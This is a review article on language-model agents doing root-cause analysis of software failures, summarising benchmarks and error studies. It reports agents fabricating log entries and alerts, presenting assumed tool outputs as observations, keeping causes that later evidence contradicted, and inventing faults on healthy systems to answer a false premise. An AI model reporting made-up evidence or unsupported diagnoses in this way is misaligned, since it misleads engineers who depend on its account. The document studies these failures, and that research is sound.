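# Language models that invent root causes in incident response, debugging and security triage

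## What a root cause is and what counts as inventing one

A root cause is the fault that started a failure, as distinct from the symptoms people notice. If a shop's web page takes twelve seconds to load, the slow page is a symptom, and a full disk on the database server might be the root cause. Root-cause analysis (RCA) means tracing a failure from its symptoms back to that fault. This is difficult in cloud software because one failure can cascade through many connected components and surface far from where it began (Riddell, Riddell et al., *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, 2026).

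Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of the work of finding root causes. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) cites deployments at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba. A model can turn many error messages into a readable explanation within minutes. It can also produce an equally readable explanation of a failure when the service is running normally. An invented root cause is a cause given for a fault that does not exist, or one given for a real fault on the basis of made-up or misread evidence.

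### What the person on duty needs

Incident response means getting a failing service running again. Suppose an engineer gets an alert that customers of an online shop cannot pay. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, tells responders in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause straight away and first make the system work as well as it can, for instance by sending traffic to a healthy cluster or switching off a subsystem. So the engineer needs a diagnosis that points to a safe action and takes only a minute or two to check. An invented cause may lead the engineer to restart a healthy database while customers still cannot pay.

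Debugging is the search for an error in program code. If a user reports that a calendar program gives the wrong weekday for 29 February, the developer needs to find out whether the current version still does this and, if so, which lines are responsible. Google asks for problem reports to give the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, the steps to reproduce it. The developer can follow those steps before changing the code to check whether the error still occurs. If a colleague has already fixed it, the code needs no change.

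Security triage means sorting reported vulnerabilities into real and unreal ones. Suppose a stranger reports that a very long file name will overflow a file-handling library's memory and let an attacker take over the machine. The library's maintainers need to know whether such a name can reach the vulnerable line, since an earlier function may reject long names. A proof of concept, which is a program or input that triggers the claimed bug, would show that it can. Automatic scanners often get this wrong. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorts 5,896 false alarms by cause and finds that a major cause, for both language-model and traditional scanners, is that the tool followed the calls between functions only part of the way.

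In each of these jobs, someone has to find out whether there is a fault before explaining it. An existence check is a test for the fault, made before diagnosis or repair. Abstention means declining to name a cause or change code because there is no fault or too little evidence of one.

### What an agent reads and how it investigates

A running system records data about itself, which engineers call telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open-source project for collecting such data, covers metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate or the share of processor capacity in use. A log is a timestamped message from a component, such as a note that it has started serving a request for the home page. A trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it. It consists of spans, each of which records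 one piece of the work and its timing. In the shop, a metric might show that payments began to fail at 14:00, and a trace might show that one failed payment spent eight seconds waiting for a single service.

None of these data are labelled "fault", and plenty of harmless activity looks like trouble. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much in ten days of data from a banking system. Root cause analysis tools usually give a model only the signals that a statistical filter flags as abnormal. Java programs routinely reclaim unused memory through garbage collection, which produces log entries containing the words "Allocation Failure". On four servers, the filter flagged these entries in 82–87% of the ten-minute windows in which nothing was wrong. It flagged one memory metric in 97% of such windows, because it compared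 the metric with only the preceding five minutes. With the whole fault-free period as the baseline, that rate fell to 4%. When a real incident occurred, the faulty component was among the candidates 99% of the time but had the largest anomaly score only 8% of the time, so a model that picks the most extreme signal on this system will nearly always blame the wrong component.

Some models get all the filtered telemetry in one prompt and answer once. Others work as agents, which call tools in a loop and use each result to choose the next step. Riddell and colleagues describe a standard version, ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), in which the model writes down a thought before each tool call. Faced with the payment failure, it might reason that payments depend on a database, request the number of open connections, read that all 100 are in use, then look up which service holds them. The loop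 ends when the model writes a diagnosis. The loop itself doesn't ensure that the diagnosis agrees with what the tools returned, or make the model test whether there was a failure to explain, so whoever builds the agent has to add those checks.

### Four errors in one checkout outage

In an invented example, a shop runs three services. Frontend displays the pages, Checkout takes the orders, and Shipping works out the delivery cost. Frontend calls Checkout, which calls Shipping. Engineers release a new version of Shipping with a badly written database query. Shipping now takes eight seconds to reply, so Checkout times out and customers see an error page. The root cause is the query. The propagation path, the chain of components through which a fault spreads from its origin to the visible symptom, runs from Shipping through Checkout to Frontend. Lee and colleagues describe the same pattern in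 a shop that researchers use to test root cause analysis, where a slow Shipping service also slows Checkout and Frontend.

An agent can invent a cause for a fault that does not exist. By Wednesday the engineers have restored the old version and every order goes through. Somebody reopens Tuesday's ticket by mistake and asks an agent why checkout is failing. The agent finds "Allocation Failure" in Checkout's logs and reports that the service has run out of memory. Placing one test order first would have shown that checkout was working.

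An agent can also name the wrong cause for a real fault. During Tuesday's outage, an agent blames Checkout for having too few worker threads because Checkout produces the most error messages. Riddell and colleagues list blaming the component where the symptom appears as one of 16 reasoning failures. A test order wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would fail too. Somebody has to follow the slow requests from Checkout into Shipping. Even an agent that follows them may not act on what it finds. Lee and colleagues examined 640 diagnoses by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 68% of them the final choice didn't match the model's own analysis of how the fault had spread.

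**Evidence that was never recorded.** An agent reports that Shipping logged a lost database connection at 14:02, but no such entry exists. The agent is right to blame Shipping, which makes the fabrication easy to miss, but an engineer who believes the entry is real will inspect the network instead of the query. Looking up every cited entry in the stored telemetry is a reliable way to catch this.

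**An agent can name the right component but give an unsupported explanation.** This time every entry the agent cites is genuine. It names Shipping, quotes its eight-second replies, and concludes that a surge of customers overloaded it, although the request rate never changed. A grader that compares only component names would give this answer full marks. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of 5,000 agent runs, finds that agents that name the right component often give an incomplete account of how the failure spread, and that the links between affected services are the weakest part of that account.

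A wrong guess is not necessarily an invented root cause. Google describes a case on App Engine, its application hosting platform, in which one customer's response times rose almost tenfold. A developer noticed that a certain kind of database call had also increased, and suspected a missing index. The team dropped that theory after seeing that images, which did not come from the database, had slowed down as well. Because the customer had a public launch the following week, the engineers recommended more processing power while the cause was still unknown. The cause turned out to be a security scanner that had triggered an old bug, creating thousands of access-control records that the application checked on every request. The team had treated the missing index as a hypothesis and tested it. It would have been an invented root cause if they had reported it as the finding based only on the correlation.

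Google warns that engineers can often find only probable causes in production systems, because several factors may act together and reproducing the outage may be impossible or unacceptable. The best available diagnosis is therefore sometimes a suspected cause, labeled as suspected.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Medical testing has separate measures for finding a condition and for recognising its absence. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines them, sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test correctly marks positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly marks negative. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, applies both to agents that repair code, and gives the name "action bias" to acting when no action is warranted. For diagnosis the measures become:

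- sensitivity = real faults that the agent reports ÷ all real faults
- specificity = healthy cases in which the agent reports no fault ÷ all healthy cases

Reporting that a fault exists is easier than naming its cause, so an agent that reports every fault can still name the wrong cause each time.

If every test case in a benchmark contains a fault, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly identified as healthy) is undefined. An agent that would find a fault in anything can then score as well as one that checks first. Tseng and colleagues criticize earlier network troubleshooting benchmarks for this and included healthy networks in their own. They wrote 200 trouble tickets for emulated computer networks. In 80 cases, the ticket accurately described a real fault; in 48, the fault was real but the ticket blamed the wrong device or cause; in 72, the network was healthy and the ticket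 was false.

Three agents each worked through all the tickets three times. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 on accurate tickets and about the same on tickets that misdescribed a real fault. On healthy networks it fell to 0.82, and the agents reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs that produced an answer, even though the answer form let them say that nothing was wrong. According to the run records, the agents in those runs typically disproved the reported symptom, then kept probing until they found a harmless oddity and presented it as the root cause. The agents with the 11% and 24% rates were built on the same model, but the one with the higher rate also had troubleshooting playbooks, which seem to have given it more things to find.

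The wording of the false tickets also mattered. The three agents together reported a fault in 35% of answered runs with one version of the tickets, and in 47% after Tseng and colleagues removed the addresses and device names from the same text. An agent's specificity evidently depends on how much of the report it can check, whereas medical statisticians generally treat specificity as a stable property of a test.

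Scoring rules can add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most benchmarks give zero for both an abstention and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%.

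The request also pushes the model towards an answer. "Why did checkout fail?" presupposes that checkout failed, and a model trained to give helpful, complete answers may assume the user wants agreement. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that models that reason before answering did not challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions about health, science and general knowledge, and suggests this as one reason. Training for helpfulness is probably only part of the explanation. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 open models through training and found that most already deferred to users before the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That stage then strengthened the habit in some models and weakened it in others.

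How much an agent's specificity matters depends on what share of alerts are real. A hypothetical company has 1,000 alerts, of which 200 reflect real faults and 800 are harmless. Its agent names a cause for every real fault and is right about 120 of them. It also names a cause for 35% of the harmless alerts, which makes 280 invented faults. The engineers therefore receive 480 diagnoses, of which 120, or 25%, are correct. On a benchmark of only the 200 real faults, the same agent would score 60%.

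If the company cuts the share of harmless alerts that get a diagnosis from 35% to 10%, those alerts produce 80 diagnoses. The total falls to 280 and the correct share rises to 43%, although the agent is no better at explaining real faults. A different mix of alerts can also raise the correct share. If 500 of the 1,000 alerts were real faults, 300 of the original agent's 675 diagnoses would be correct, or 44%.

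That calculation assumes the added check never stops the agent from diagnosing a real fault. Suppose it stops the agent on 40 of the 200 real faults, and the agent would have explained 24 of those correctly. The engineers then receive 240 diagnoses, of which 96, or 40%, are correct. They have 216 fewer wrong diagnoses to chase than with the original agent, and 24 fewer right ones to act on. The check is worth having only if losing one right diagnosis harms the company less than chasing nine wrong ones.

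## Misread telemetry: 1,675 diagnoses of the OpenRCA incidents

OpenRCA is a public set of 335 software failures for testing whether a language model can find a root cause in telemetry. Every incident contains at least one fault, and the model learns the number from the question, so the benchmark can't measure specificity. It can show how agents read the evidence of a real fault, and they misread it in most of the runs that researchers have examined closely.

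### The incidents and the agent

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its failures from a competition series on automated operations, covering a telecom database system, a bank and an online market. The team cut 1,753 failure records to 412 to balance the three sets, then had three experienced engineers check whether the telemetry pointed to the recorded cause. That left 335 incidents (51 from the telecom system, 136 from the bank and 148 from the market), with 68.5 GB of metrics, logs and traces.

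A complete answer names the component where the failure began, the time it began and the reason, such as heavy disk reading. Most questions ask for only one or two of these. A typical one states that the market system had one failure between 09:00 and 09:30 on 20 March 2022 and asks for the component and the reason. The model also gets lists of all the possible components and reasons. It scores one point if every requested element is right and zero otherwise. A time counts as right if it is within a minute of the correct one.

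Half an hour of this telemetry is far more than a model can read at once, so Xu and colleagues built RCA-agent, which has two parts that each use a language model. The controller reasons about the failure and decides what to check next. The executor turns each instruction into Python code, runs it on the telemetry and describes the result in words. If told to check whether any database ran short of memory, for example, the executor might write code that calculates a normal range for each database, then report that one of them left its range at 23:10. The controller plans its next step from that reply without seeing the code or the readings.

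Xu and colleagues describe one of the agent's successes on the bank data. The question asked only which component had failed. The agent found abnormal readings on several machines, followed the calls between them to an application server, Tomcat01, and read that server's logs. It concluded that Tomcat01 was losing network packets and might be leaking memory. Tomcat01 was the right component, but the recorded reason was network latency. The answer still earned the full point. (A later benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, also labels the causal process.)

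Even with this leniency, the first scores were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in 2025, with 11.3% of incidents fully correct, which is also the top score on the leaderboard on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) page. No model solved a question that asked for all three elements.

### How the runs went wrong

An engineer can't tell from a score of 11% what to fix. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran RCA-agent on all 335 incidents with five models and studied the resulting 1,675 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.5% of incidents fully correct, GPT-5 mini 8.4%, GPT-OSS 120B 6.9%, Solar Pro 2 5.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 3.9%.

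Kim and colleagues had too many transcripts to read by hand, so they used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read them. Claude first described whatever went wrong in its own words. The researchers merged those descriptions into 12 types of error and wrote a yes-or-no question for each. Claude then answered the questions for every run, and the researchers checked each classification before counting it. One run could contain several errors.

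| Error | What the question asked | Share of runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated interpretation | Did the agent misinterpret what the data mean? | 71.2% | 67–80% |
| Incomplete exploration | Did it skip a relevant metric or component? | 63.9% | 54–74% |
| Symptom taken for cause | Did it mistake a symptom for the root cause? | 39.9% | 34–45% |
| No cross-validation | Did it fail to check a finding against another source? | 18.6% | 12–35% |

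The agents also relied on a single kind of telemetry in 27% of runs and looked at the wrong time window in 23%, mostly because they confused time zones.

The question behind the 71.2% covers plain misreadings of the data as well as the behaviour Kim and colleagues describe, in which agents impose a coherent story on data that do not support it. A misreading is a different error from citing a log entry that no tool returned. The team does not report how often the human checkers overruled the model, so it is hard to know how much the rates depend on who did the labelling.

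Agents misread data in 71.2% of runs and skipped cross-validation in only 18.6%, so in at least 52% of runs they misread data without being marked down for failing to consult a second source. Consulting a second source evidently doesn't help much if the agent misunderstands what it finds there.

### The right numbers and a false story

In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) describe their agent, which runs GPT-5.2 and works from a table of abnormal readings that ordinary code has prepared. In one incident from the market system, the recorded cause was network latency in the shopping-cart service. The agent was given the decisive reading: the service's response time was up by 1,977%, and later by 34,337%. The agent listed the cart service as a candidate with the right start time, but then ruled it out as "mostly symptom" because the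 cart's container showed no shortage of processor capacity or memory. It instead named as the cause a server whose readings were larger in absolute terms and had gone wrong earlier.

Every number in that diagnosis was real, so checking the cited readings would not have exposed the mistake. The reason for ruling out the cart service was wrong, because a network delay doesn't necessarily exhaust a service's processor or memory. Gopal and Krishnan suggest requiring the agent to state which signal it checked before it eliminates a candidate, and to justify the elimination against the readings it has already listed, which would let a reviewer see the faulty step.

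An agent can also misdiagnose an incident because it doesn't know what is normal for the system. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a latency spike in the telecom system at about 02:15. The agent found the right period but blamed the network-error counter that had made the biggest jump, although that counter is always noisy under load. The actual cause was a container that had run out of processor capacity. Its reading had risen from a baseline near zero, but only modestly in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues found that the faulty component seldom has the largest anomaly score, which suggests that agents will often make this mistake.

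### Attempts at repair

Kim and colleagues first tried changing the controller's prompt. They tested two versions on 70 bank tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their five models. One made the controller write a hypothesis for each family of metrics, to stop it from looking only at processor use. The other described the common errors and told the controller to avoid them.

Neither prompt meaningfully improved the diagnoses. The hypothesis prompt led the agent to consider memory use and other metrics it had ignored, but it still misread the data about as often as before. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

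The team then changed the agent so that the executor returned its code and full output, including error messages, and the controller passed on its whole analysis and the overall goal. Communication errors, such as code that didn't follow the controller's instructions, fell by about 14 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 15 with Claude Sonnet 4. Runs took 22% less time because the agents needed fewer steps.

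The effect on diagnosis was much smaller. On 41 bank tasks, fully correct answers rose from 0 to 2 with GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 with Solar Pro 2. Differences this small could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues do not report the rate of hallucinated interpretation under the fuller protocol, so the protocol may have fixed the miscommunication without reducing the misreading.

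Their conclusion that prompts cannot fix misreading is probably too strong, because both of their prompts contained general advice. Gopal and Krishnan instead put facts about the system into the prompt. They had a model study diagnoses from one deployment of the market system, together with the recorded answers, and write rules for telling faults apart. On a second deployment with the same services, the rules raised the number of solved incidents from 11 to 28 out of 78, correcting 19 wrong answers and making 2 right answers wrong. When the model wrote rules from only the names of the faults and metrics, the agent solved 15.

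In one incident from the first deployment, the shipping service read 2,410 MB from disk in one measurement, against about 16 MB for the checkout service. Without rules, the agent noted "very large fs reads" at Shipping, dismissed the reads because they began later, and named Checkout as the root cause. Gopal and Krishnan then supplied a hand-written rule that treats sustained reads above 100 MB per measurement as a sign of a disk-reading fault. With the rule, the agent wrote down both figures, compared them and chose Shipping. However, someone must already have diagnosed enough incidents on a similar system to know the rule.

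### Is the architecture to blame?

Kim and colleagues blame the agent's architecture. The five models they tested differ in maker, price and ability and share only the two-part design, yet each misread data in at least two-thirds of runs.

Kim and colleagues didn't compare that design with any other, though, and the models also worked on the same incidents and had their errors labelled by the same model. Language models may also have a common weakness at interpreting telemetry. Kim and colleagues come close to this explanation when they call hallucinated interpretation "a structural property of the generation process", which is a claim about models. Even with the same architecture, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three times as many incidents as Claude Sonnet 4.

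Testing the claim requires varying the model and the agent separately. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, using 90 incidents from eight public datasets. They compared RCA-agent with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which writes its own analysis code and sees the output directly.

| Model | RCA-agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 86% |

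Changing the agent raised the score by 37 points with the first model and 22 with the second. Changing the model raised it by 31 points in RCA-agent and 17 in Codex, so the two changes had similar effects. These scores measure only whether the agent named the right component, and only 14 of the 90 incidents come from OpenRCA.

The results on OpenRCA itself were more mixed. Huang and colleagues found that Codex beat RCA-agent with GPT-5.5 (44.9% against 31.8%) and with GLM-5.2 (46.1% against 36.8%). With DeepSeek-V4, RCA-agent won by 28.0% to 20.2%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it roughly tied with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex. They tested only the latest fifth of the incidents, so a few cases could shift these numbers. Still, a general agent's freedom seems to help only when the model is good enough to use it.

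Knowledge of the system is a third factor. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, an agent that follows workflows built from troubleshooting documents. With DeepSeek-V3, an older model, RCAFlow solved 34–47% of incidents on each of the three systems, while RCA-agent with the same model solved 5–7%. Without its knowledge base, RCAFlow solved 10–16%.

### EviRCA: extracting the evidence first

If agents misread the evidence they find, one remedy is to have ordinary code do the searching. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) searches the telemetry this way before the model receives anything, so the same half-hour of data always yields the same evidence.

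The code first works out how each metric behaves over a full day, then applies a test suited to that behaviour. For example, a metric that is normally near zero must rise above an absolute minimum to be flagged, because even a negligible rise from zero is huge in relative terms. The code also searches the traces for slow or failed calls and the logs for bursts of messages typical of a fault. For each component with an abnormal resource, it writes an "evidence card" with the start time, the supporting readings and the possible reasons. If several containers on one server slow down together, it adds a card for the server.

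The model then reasons over the cards. It can use a fixed set of read-only tools to look up the readings behind them and sample the logs, but it can't write code. The start time in its answer comes from the card.

Wang and colleagues describe a telecom failure between 04:00 and 04:30. The code produced six cards: two databases with brief connection spikes, two slow containers and two servers with busy processors. A measure of service quality for customers worsened at 04:19, so the model dismissed the database spikes, which had ended by about 04:03. One container, docker_006, had the highest latency, and its processor use stayed extreme from 04:19 onward. Another container on the same server was healthy, which was evidence against a server-wide shortage. The model correctly named a processor fault in docker_006.

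EviRCA got 43.9% of the 335 incidents fully correct with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 13.1% for RCA-agent using the same model. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the figures were 40.6% and 13.4%. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). This is strong evidence that the design around the model matters, although EviRCA changes several things at once and includes a description of each system's structure.

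Preparing the evidence in code stops the model from making up readings, but the model can still misjudge real ones. Among EviRCA's failures on incidents with a single fault, the true component was missing from the cards in only 22.5%. In 35% the model chose a downstream component with a stronger anomaly, in 21% it picked the wrong reason, and in 14% it got the propagation path wrong.

When no signal is strong enough for a card, EviRCA's code passes the model the signals that came closest, so the model always has a candidate cause. This is reasonable in the benchmark, where every incident contains a fault, but it would be risky elsewhere. On a healthy system, it would supply the kind of harmless oddity that Tseng and colleagues' agents presented as root causes.

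When Wang and colleagues removed this feature in their tests, the share of bank incidents solved fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 4 incidents out of 136. This is a rough guide to how many fewer incidents the agent would solve if it didn't have the feature and were allowed to abstain.

### Bad reasoning or ambiguous data

Sometimes the telemetry may not single out one cause, however carefully it is read. Gopal and Krishnan tried to distinguish these cases from bad reasoning in 70 market incidents. They gave a second agent the recorded answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading there. They compared that chain with the original diagnosis, separately for component, reason and time. They counted a reasoning gap when the first agent had failed to use evidence that was there, and data ambiguity when no available source contained the signal.

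The original agent got 130 elements wrong. The audit attributed 120 of these errors to reasoning gaps and 10 to ambiguity, and 8 of those 10 concerned the reason for the failure. Two site reliability engineers independently judged a sample of 30. Excluding items marked unsure, one agreed with the audit on 25 of 28 and the other on 27 of 28, and they agreed with each other on 23 of 27.

The figure of 10 is a minimum, so the result may be less damning for the model than it looks. The auditing agent and the engineers both knew the answer. Anyone who knows that the cart service was at fault can find readings that fit, even if an investigator without the answer would have had equally good grounds to suspect three other components. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this.

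The timing of the incidents also suggests more ambiguity than the audit found. In this deployment the faults came a median of 26.6 minutes apart, while each question covers 30 minutes, so many windows contain traces of a neighbouring fault. This may explain why Gopal and Krishnan's agent did better without an instruction to prefer whichever candidate became abnormal first, which was based on the fact that causes precede effects. When they deleted it, the number of solved incidents on the second deployment rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. They suspect that the earliest anomaly in a window is often left over from the previous fault, but they haven't tested this.

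Bi and colleagues found missing evidence on a wider scale. They screened 542 incidents from public datasets and discarded 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault in the telemetry.

Wang and colleagues think much of the remaining error on OpenRCA comes from real ambiguity. Both of their models failed on 81–87% of the incidents that at least one of them failed on. But both models read the same cards and used the same tools, which could also explain the shared failures. Kim and colleagues' inference about architecture has the same weakness.

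When the data fit two causes equally well, OpenRCA gives no credit for a shortlist or for declining to choose, so it rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Scores with 2026 models

The best results are now several times higher than the 4–13% that Kim and colleagues measured, although they come from different subsets of the incidents.

| Agent | Model | Incidents | Fully correct | Reported by |
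|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | all 335 | 11.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| RCA-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | all 335 | 12.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| RCA-agent | GPT-5.2 | all 335 | 22.1% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| EviRCA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | all 335 | 43.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Codex | GLM-5.2 | latest fifth | 46.1% | Huang and colleagues |
| OpsHarness | GPT-5.5 | latest fifth | 58.0% | Huang and colleagues |

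The GPT-5.2 figure pools the results for the three systems, while the two figures from Huang and colleagues are averages that weight each system equally. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

OpsHarness, which has the highest score, is Huang and colleagues' own system. It adds a store of knowledge and diagnostic methods to a general coding agent. After each incident, the user enters the actual cause, and OpsHarness extracts rules from its successes and failures. It keeps a new rule only if the rule improves results on the incidents it came from and doesn't worsen them on others. OpsHarness scored 58.0% after learning from the earlier four-fifths of the incidents, so that score is what a team might hope for after months of recording confirmed causes. With that learning switched off, it scored about 43%.

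An average can also mislead an engineer who looks after one system. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn against recommending the method with the best pooled score for every system. EviRCA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 62.7% of the telecom incidents but only 29.7% of the market ones. In about nine out of ten of its failures on network faults in the market system, the true component was missing from its evidence cards.

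## Evidence that was never in the alerts: the Waterloo experiment

An agent that has to search gigabytes of telemetry can go wrong before it starts to reason, for instance because its code fails or it never opens the right file. Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo removed the search by giving each model a list of ready-made alerts and a map of the system, then asking it to explain the alerts. In 44–52% of the runs they examined, depending on how the model worked, the model still based at least one proposed cause on an alert, metric, log or trace that did not exist.

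### The alerts, the map and the models

The team took 152 faults from GAIA, a public dataset recorded on a small test application, and 148 from the market system in OpenRCA. Each case contained exactly one deliberately injected fault.

Ordinary code turned the telemetry into alerts. It flagged any metric more than three standard deviations from its mean, any call between services that was unusually slow or returned an error code, and any log message that was rare or marked as an error. An alert might record that a component's outgoing network traffic rose at 8:44:48. The map was a knowledge graph of the system's components and the links between them, such as which services a service calls and which machine hosts it. The researchers built the graph by hand from documentation and configuration files.

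They tested six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (in versions with 4 and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion each) and Command R+ (104 billion). The models worked in three ways:

- In the one-pass workflow, the model received all the alerts and the whole map, and answered once.
- In ReAct, it received the alerts and looked up parts of the map with tools, reasoning before each call.
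- In Plan-and-Execute, it first wrote a plan, then carried out the steps with the same tools and revised the plan as it went.

DeepSeek-R1 couldn't call tools, so it worked only in one pass, which left 16 combinations of model and workflow. Testing each combination on 300 faults in four input formats took 19,200 runs. In the other 28,800 of the 48,000 runs, the team withheld the logs, the metrics or the traces to see how much each contributed.

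### Sixteen reasoning failures

The researchers read 170 outputs and drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures. They then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of the runs for these failures. The percentages below come from *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), the master's thesis behind the paper.

| Failure | What the model does | One pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or other record that does not exist | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
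| Metric interpretation error | Misreads what a metric means | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Temporal misordering | Names a cause that came after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that neither alerts nor map support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Unjustified instance specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
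| Arbitrary evidence selection | Follows some alerts and ignores stronger ones | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Evidential insufficiency | Relies on real but weak evidence | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Simulation or role confusion | Treats an assumed tool output as fact | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Excessive speculation | Speculates at length instead of checking | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
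| Repetition or failure to resume | Repeats itself without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Anchoring bias | Settles on one cause early and neglects others | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Invalid inference pattern | Commits a logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Internal contradiction | Makes statements that cannot both be true | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculates | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

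Every answer had to contain three hypotheses, and a run counts towards a failure's percentage if any of the three shows that failure. If each hypothesis had the same independent chance of containing fabricated evidence, the 44% for ReAct would correspond to about 18% of hypotheses. The table understates some failures because GPT-5 was instructed to skip the remaining checks on a hypothesis, including the one for unsupported causal links, once it found fabricated evidence there.

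Two authors independently reviewed 30 of the judged runs and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That supports the results for the common categories, but 30 runs are too few to show how well GPT-5 recognises a failure that occurs once in twenty runs. The judge's full prompt, printed in the thesis, includes the true root cause and an instruction not to mark a failure merely because a diagnosis is wrong. Knowing the answer may still have made GPT-5 stricter with wrong diagnoses.

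### Four ways of inventing evidence

Four of these failures amount to invention, and the judge's prompt gives an example of each.

In the example of fabricated evidence, a model reports increased disk activity on a database service, but the alerts contain no such record. GPT-5 had to scan the alerts up to three times for a record matching the component, metric and time before labeling evidence as fabricated. Fabricated evidence is therefore a narrower category than Kim and colleagues' hallucinated interpretation, which includes misreadings of real data.

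A model can also cite genuine alerts and invent the connection between them. In the example of spurious causal attribution, it blames delays in a shipping service on heavy disk writing on a machine called node-6, because node-6 supposedly hosts the service, but the map contains no such link. This failure appeared in 60–84% of runs, even though GPT-5 didn't count plausible speculation that fitted the map and the alerts. The University of Waterloo's web page *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* lists fabricated evidence as one of the two most common failures, but unsupported causal links were more common in the thesis's figures.

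Sometimes a model doesn't use its tools. It writes that it cannot call them, so it will assume that the log shows a refused connection. It then reports the refused connection in its final answer as something it observed. This happened in 6–7% of the agent runs.

In the fourth example, a model proposes that Redis, an in-memory data store, may have been discarding data. A tool then returns normal readings for Redis, but the final answer still gives discarded data as the cause. An engineer who reads only that answer can't tell that the agent had already received evidence against it. This failure occurred in 5% of ReAct runs and 13% of Plan-and-Execute runs. The near-zero rate for one-pass runs means little because those runs call no tools, so the model receives no later evidence to ignore.

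### Accuracy compared with guessing

Riddell and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct if it named both the right component and the right type of fault. GAIA has 10 possible locations and 5 fault types, which makes 50 combinations, so three random guesses include the right one 6% of the time. The market system has 56 locations and 15 fault types, or 840 combinations, so three random guesses include the right one about 0.4% of the time.

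Qwen 3 32B did best on both datasets. At least one of its three hypotheses was correct in 36% of GAIA runs when it worked in one pass, and in 9% of market runs when it used ReAct. Both figures are far above chance but too low for an engineer to act on a diagnosis without checking it.

Some models were worse than chance at parts of the task. On GAIA, three random guesses include the right component 30% of the time. Llama 3.2 scored 31% in one pass, 23% with ReAct and 5% with Plan-and-Execute. 77% of its Plan-and-Execute runs ended in an execution error without a usable answer, as did 87% of Qwen 3 4B's.

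The larger models gained little from working as agents. On GAIA, Qwen 3 32B fell from 36% in one pass to 35% with ReAct and 30% with Plan-and-Execute, while Llama 3.3 stayed between 29% and 31%. On average, ReAct took 40% longer than one pass, and Plan-and-Execute took 354% longer. Working as agents did help in some cases on the market system, where ReAct raised Qwen 3 4B's score from 4% to 8%.

The experiment's design probably explains part of this, because the tools returned only the map and the alerts, which the one-pass models already had. An agent that can query the original telemetry has more to gain from investigating, so these results don't show that agent workflows are useless for root cause analysis in general.

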